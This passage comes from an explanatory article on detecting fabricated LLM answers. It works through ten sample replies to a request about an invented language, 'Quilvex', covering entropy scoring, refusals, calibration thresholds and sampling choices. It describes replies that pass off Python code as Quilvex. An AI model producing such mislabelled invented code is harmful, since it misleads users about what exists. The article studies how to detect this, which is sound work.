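Leaving the refusals out lowers the entropy but raises its share of the maximum, since seven replies can reach only 1.95 nats. If *r* is the share of replies that refuse, the totals are related by

entropy of all replies = entropy of refusing or not + (1 − *r*) × entropy of the programs.

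For the Quilvex replies, this is 0.61 + 0.7 × 1.75, or 1.83. The total doesn't show how much came from each part. Five refusals and five copies of one Python program have an entropy of 0.69 nats, all from the split between refusing and answering. Dropping the refusals makes the entropy zero, so a repeated fabrication looks like knowledge. Reporting the refusals separately preserves the one sign of trouble, that the model refused half the time.

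How strongly a refusal suggests that a language doesn't exist depends on how often the model wrongly refuses requests about real languages. At the rate of wrongful refusals in Dasu and colleagues' tests, ten replies about a popular language would include at least one refusal less than 1% of the time. If a model wrongly refuses 20% of requests about a rare language, that figure rises to 89%.

Software that groups replies strictly by meaning may also split the refusals. Reply 1 asks for documentation, reply 4 suspects a misspelling and reply 9 denies that the language exists. Counting them as three groups instead of one raises the entropy from 1.83 to 2.16 nats. Ten refusals for ten different reasons would score the maximum of 2.30 nats, even though the model had invented nothing. The software should therefore identify refusals before it groups anything.

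The reasons are still worth recording. *RefusalBench* (2025) calls for one kind of refusal when a question has a false premise, such as a company's nonexistent "Mars division", and another when information is missing. Reply 9 treats Quilvex as a false premise, while reply 1 treats it mainly as missing information. If Quilvex turned out to be a private language, only reply 9 would be wrong.

### One program among nine refusals

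Suppose that nine replies are refusals and the tenth contains a Quilvex program. The entropy is only 0.33 nats, which would be too low to raise a flag under most thresholds. Leaving out the refusals lowers it to zero, because only one answer remains. Yet a user who receives the tenth reply is just as misled as if all ten had been invented.

The entropy is a score for the prompt, but this user needs a score for one reply. A method like Manakul and colleagues' SelfCheckGPT can provide one by comparing that reply with the others. None of the nine refusals supports the claims about the program, so if the judge treats a refusal as a "no", those claims score 1, the highest level of suspicion. Each refusal is supported by eight of the other nine replies, so it scores about 0.11. If the judge instead treats a refusal as neither supporting nor contradicting the claims about the program, those claims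 score only 0.5, so the judge's instructions need to cover refusals.

Unanimous refusal doesn't rule out fabrication. A model that fabricates 10% of the time will refuse ten times in a row in about 35% of tests. After ten refusals out of ten, the fabrication rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

### Hedged replies and unlabelled Python

Reply 6 contains a warning that Quilvex may not exist, followed by a program. Published marking rules differ on whether such a reply is a refusal. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) has rules under which a reply can count as abstaining if it expresses caveats, makes assumptions or points out a problem with the question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which concerns robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. The refusal rate for the ten Quilvex replies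 is therefore 40% if reply 6 is counted as a refusal and 30% if it is counted as an answer. Moving reply 6 into the refusal group also lowers the entropy from 1.83 to 1.61 nats.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this choice by recording separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. In one experiment, the researchers artificially pushed five models toward abstaining. Four mostly abstained without attempting an answer. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88% of its replies but also attempted an answer in 60%. Of the 180 replies that did both, 173 rejected the question's premise instead of hedging an answer to it.

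The count for Quilvex should record whether each reply doubts that the language exists and whether it supplies invented content. Four of the ten replies express doubt and seven supply invented content; reply 6 does both. Its doubt is evidence about the prompt, but the reply still counts as a fabrication.

Replies 2 and 8 also count as fabrications because they label Python code as Quilvex. Reply 4 does not, since it offers Python under its own name. It helps to record whether each program runs unchanged in a real language. If most do, their agreement probably reflects the model's default language. This isn't proof, because some real languages are designed to accept another's code, as TypeScript accepts JavaScript.

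### Choosing a threshold

A system that acts on these scores needs a threshold. Developers usually choose one with a calibration set, which is made up of test cases whose correct classification they already know. Here it would contain requests about popular languages, rare languages and invented names. They sample answers to each request in the same way, then count how many real languages each possible threshold would flag (false alarms) and how many invented ones it would let through (misses).

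In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question five times, choosing D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of these answers was 1.92 bits, above a calibrated threshold of 1.34 bits, so the system passed the question to a model with 3 billion parameters, which correctly chose B.

The ten Quilvex replies would exceed that threshold too, but reusing it would be a mistake. Entropy can reach at most 1.61 nats with five samples and 2.30 with ten, so a threshold set for one sample size doesn't suit another. Programs also vary more than multiple-choice answers.

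The wording of the calibration requests can also affect how often models refuse. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes questions that models declined when the prompt offered "Unknown" as an option. Without that option, the models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding "say so if you don't know this language" to a request could similarly increase refusals about real languages, so the calibration requests should include it too.

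A small calibration set gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a threshold flags two of 20 real languages, the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%. If it flags 20 of 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%. Even a large set needs to include rare languages, or the threshold may flag most of them.

The value of a flag also depends on how common invented names are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of invented languages and 10% of real ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, each naming a different language.

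| Invented languages among the 1,000 | Invented ones flagged | Real ones flagged | Chance that a flagged language is invented | Chance that an unflagged language is invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

Most flags would be false alarms on a general coding service, where almost everyone asks about real languages, but most would be correct among names that a search has already failed to find. Error rates on ordinary questions vary just as widely. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucination rates from 4% to 78% across combinations of model and question set, with a median of 27%.

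The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an invented language is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever the chance that the language is invented exceeds 1 in 10. But accepting more false alarms doesn't always catch many more errors. Pawar and colleagues found that raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% substantially increased the share of errors caught on three of their seven tests, but made little difference on their financial summaries and long filings. The best detector also sometimes changed with the permitted rate.

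### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) gives a method for combining several scores while limiting false alarms. The method corrects for the extra false alarms that each added score would create if any high score were enough to raise a flag.

The calibration set contains only prompts that the model answers correctly. For each score, the method calculates how unusual a new prompt is compared with that set:

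*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts).

If 19 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the Quilvex request, *p* is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The method puts the *p*-values for its *K* scores in order and raises a flag if, for any position *j*, the *j*th smallest is no greater than

(*j*/*K*) × *α* / [(1 + *ε*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)],

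where *α* is the permitted false-alarm rate and *ε* is a safety margin. With four scores, a 10% limit and *ε* close to zero, the four cut-offs are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the *p*-values for Quilvex are 0.020, 0.022, 0.2 and 0.5. The smallest misses its cut-off, but the next one meets 0.024, so the method raises a flag. Two fairly unusual scores together can therefore do what neither could do alone.

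The theorem behind the method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the false-alarm rate stays below *α*. It requires a large enough calibration set and assumes that new prompts the model can answer have scores distributed like those in the set. A set of Python and Java requests would not meet that assumption for Hollywood. The theorem does not guarantee how many fabrications the method will catch.

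Li and colleagues combined semantic entropy, a variant of it and two measures of similarity between answers, and tested the method on four models with 20 samples per prompt. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 82% to 91% of the prompts that produced hallucinations on a trivia test, and 57% to 71% on questions about a passage. Semantic entropy alone caught 76% to 87% on trivia and 51% to 57% on the passage questions. The combined method was best for three of the four models on trivia, but on the passage questions, at least one individual score beat it for every model. Its main advantage is that it doesn't rely on a single score that might work badly. One similarity measure, for example, caught only 30% to 57% on trivia.

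These results do not fully test the guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong theoretical guarantee, and they adjusted the cut-offs empirically to reach the 10% rate.

The labels also fit Quilvex poorly. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference answer, so a refusal would usually count as a hallucination. A developer could change this by using refusals as the reference answers for invented languages. But a prompt counted as free of hallucination if at least 18 of its 20 answers were correct, so a prompt that produced 18 refusals and two invented programs would still pass. The guarantee applies to prompts rather than individual answers, so it does not protect the users who receive those two programs.

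### How many samples, and at what temperature

More samples give a better estimate of how much a model's answers vary, but the improvement soon slows. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) compares ways of estimating semantic entropy with three models and four question sets. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 combinations of model and question set.

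| Way of estimating entropy | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the answers in each group | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The Bayesian estimate allows for meanings that haven't appeared yet and uses the probability of each sampled answer. A single sampled answer with a probability of 0.95 is enough to show that the entropy is low. The system can therefore stop early on easy prompts and draw more samples on uncertain ones. On average, Ciosek and colleagues matched the original method with only 59% as many samples.

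This saving would probably be smaller for whole Quilvex programs. A program with 12 independent choices, each with a probability of 75%, has a probability of only about 3%, from which we can infer little about the entropy, so the method is better suited to short questions about the language.

Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples. Ten gave the best average across six text-based tests, but the best number differed between tests. For detecting a rare fabrication among refusals, though, more samples always help. If a model fabricates 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one fabrication is 41% with five samples, 65% with ten and 88% with 20.

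There is no single best temperature. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that raising it from 0.6 to 1 increased semantic entropy's AUROC on trivia only slightly for a small Llama model, from 0.816 to 0.821, while SelfCheckGPT's rose from 0.84 to 0.87. Pawar and colleagues found larger effects with a classifier that combines disagreement and token probabilities. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that combine several facts.

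Refusal rates can change even more. Under the simple formula for refusals used earlier, a model that refuses 90% of the time at temperature 1 would refuse 98.8% of the time at 0.5, and fabrications would fall from one reply in 10 to one in 82. Developers should therefore sample at the temperature users get when estimating how often users will see a fabrication. They can use a higher temperature to look for disagreement, as long as they calibrate the threshold at that temperature.

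### Cheaper substitutes for ten replies

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one reply, and grouping them adds more. *Decoding Memories* (2025) describes a way to save computation by reusing text that recurs across samples. A lower temperature makes more text recur but reveals less uncertainty, so the researchers chose 0.8 as a compromise.

Diversion decoding tests how strongly a model favours its first answer. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) generate the model's most likely answer, then ask the question again. Software rejects any word too similar to the first answer and makes the model continue with its next most likely token. When asked for the capital of France, the model keeps returning to Paris, even producing "Par-ee". It changes its answer from Mississippi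 to Utah after two rejections when asked which US state was last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition.

A classifier then uses six measurements, including the number of rejected tokens and how likely they were, to predict whether the first answer is wrong. On 3,600 trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.78 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy on both. The method took a median of 3.6 times as much computation as one reply. Abdeen and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,300 marked questions from the same collection, an advantage semantic entropy did not have. The method also needs token probabilities, and they designed it for short factual answers.

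With Quilvex, diversion decoding could reveal that a model switches easily from `def` to `fn`. But a strong habit of writing Python would make the model hard to divert, just as knowledge does, so the method would probably miss the same repeated fabrications that sampling misses. It could also misjudge a refusal. If the model first answers "I don't know Quilvex", rejecting that answer may push it into inventing a program, and the classifier might then treat the correct refusal as suspect.

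Villani and colleagues use only one reply. Their score compares the average and highest entropy of its tokens with the entropies of tokens in correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 on eight question sets, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for semantic entropy. They set up and tested the score on the same answers, so it may perform worse on new questions. In a program, the highest entropy could also come from a harmless choice, such as a variable's name. This method, too, would miss a fabrication written with high confidence.

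### After a flag

Farquhar and colleagues at OATML suggest that a system can respond to high entropy by declining to answer, warning the user or searching for better information. Passing the request to a larger model, as in the multiple-choice example, is less likely to help with Quilvex, because its grammar doesn't exist and no model can have learned it.

The response can depend on how many of the replies refused and whether the programs agree.

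| Ten replies | Response |
|---|---|
| All refuse | Give the refusal and ask for documentation |
| Some refuse | Withhold the programs and look up the language |
| None refuse, and the programs contradict one another | Withhold the programs and look up the language |
| None refuse, and the programs agree | Look up the language if its name is unfamiliar |

A search takes little time, so even weak evidence can justify one. Declining a request does more harm if the language is real, so it should require stronger evidence, such as a failed search as well as a high score. A system could therefore use one threshold for searching and a higher one for declining.

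Like Ravuri's method, the system in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) can decline to answer when no group of matching programs is large enough. If a similar system for Quilvex counted refusals as a group and returned a reply from the largest group, it would return a refusal when nine of ten replies refused. It would also return a refusal for the original ten replies if a group of three were large enough, since no program appears more than twice. But if four of those replies had contained the same Python program, it would have returned that program.

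If a search finds nothing, the next step is to ask the user. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which is about turning descriptions of business problems into mathematical models, separates errors that a system can correct using only the description from errors that require more information from the user. The Quilvex request needs more information from the user. A question such as "Do you have a manual or an example program?" would also let the user correct a misspelled name.

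The model can try to reverse the list in Quilvex if it has a manual for the language. Otherwise, the system should decline to write Quilvex code, but it can still offer a Python version, clearly labelled as Python.
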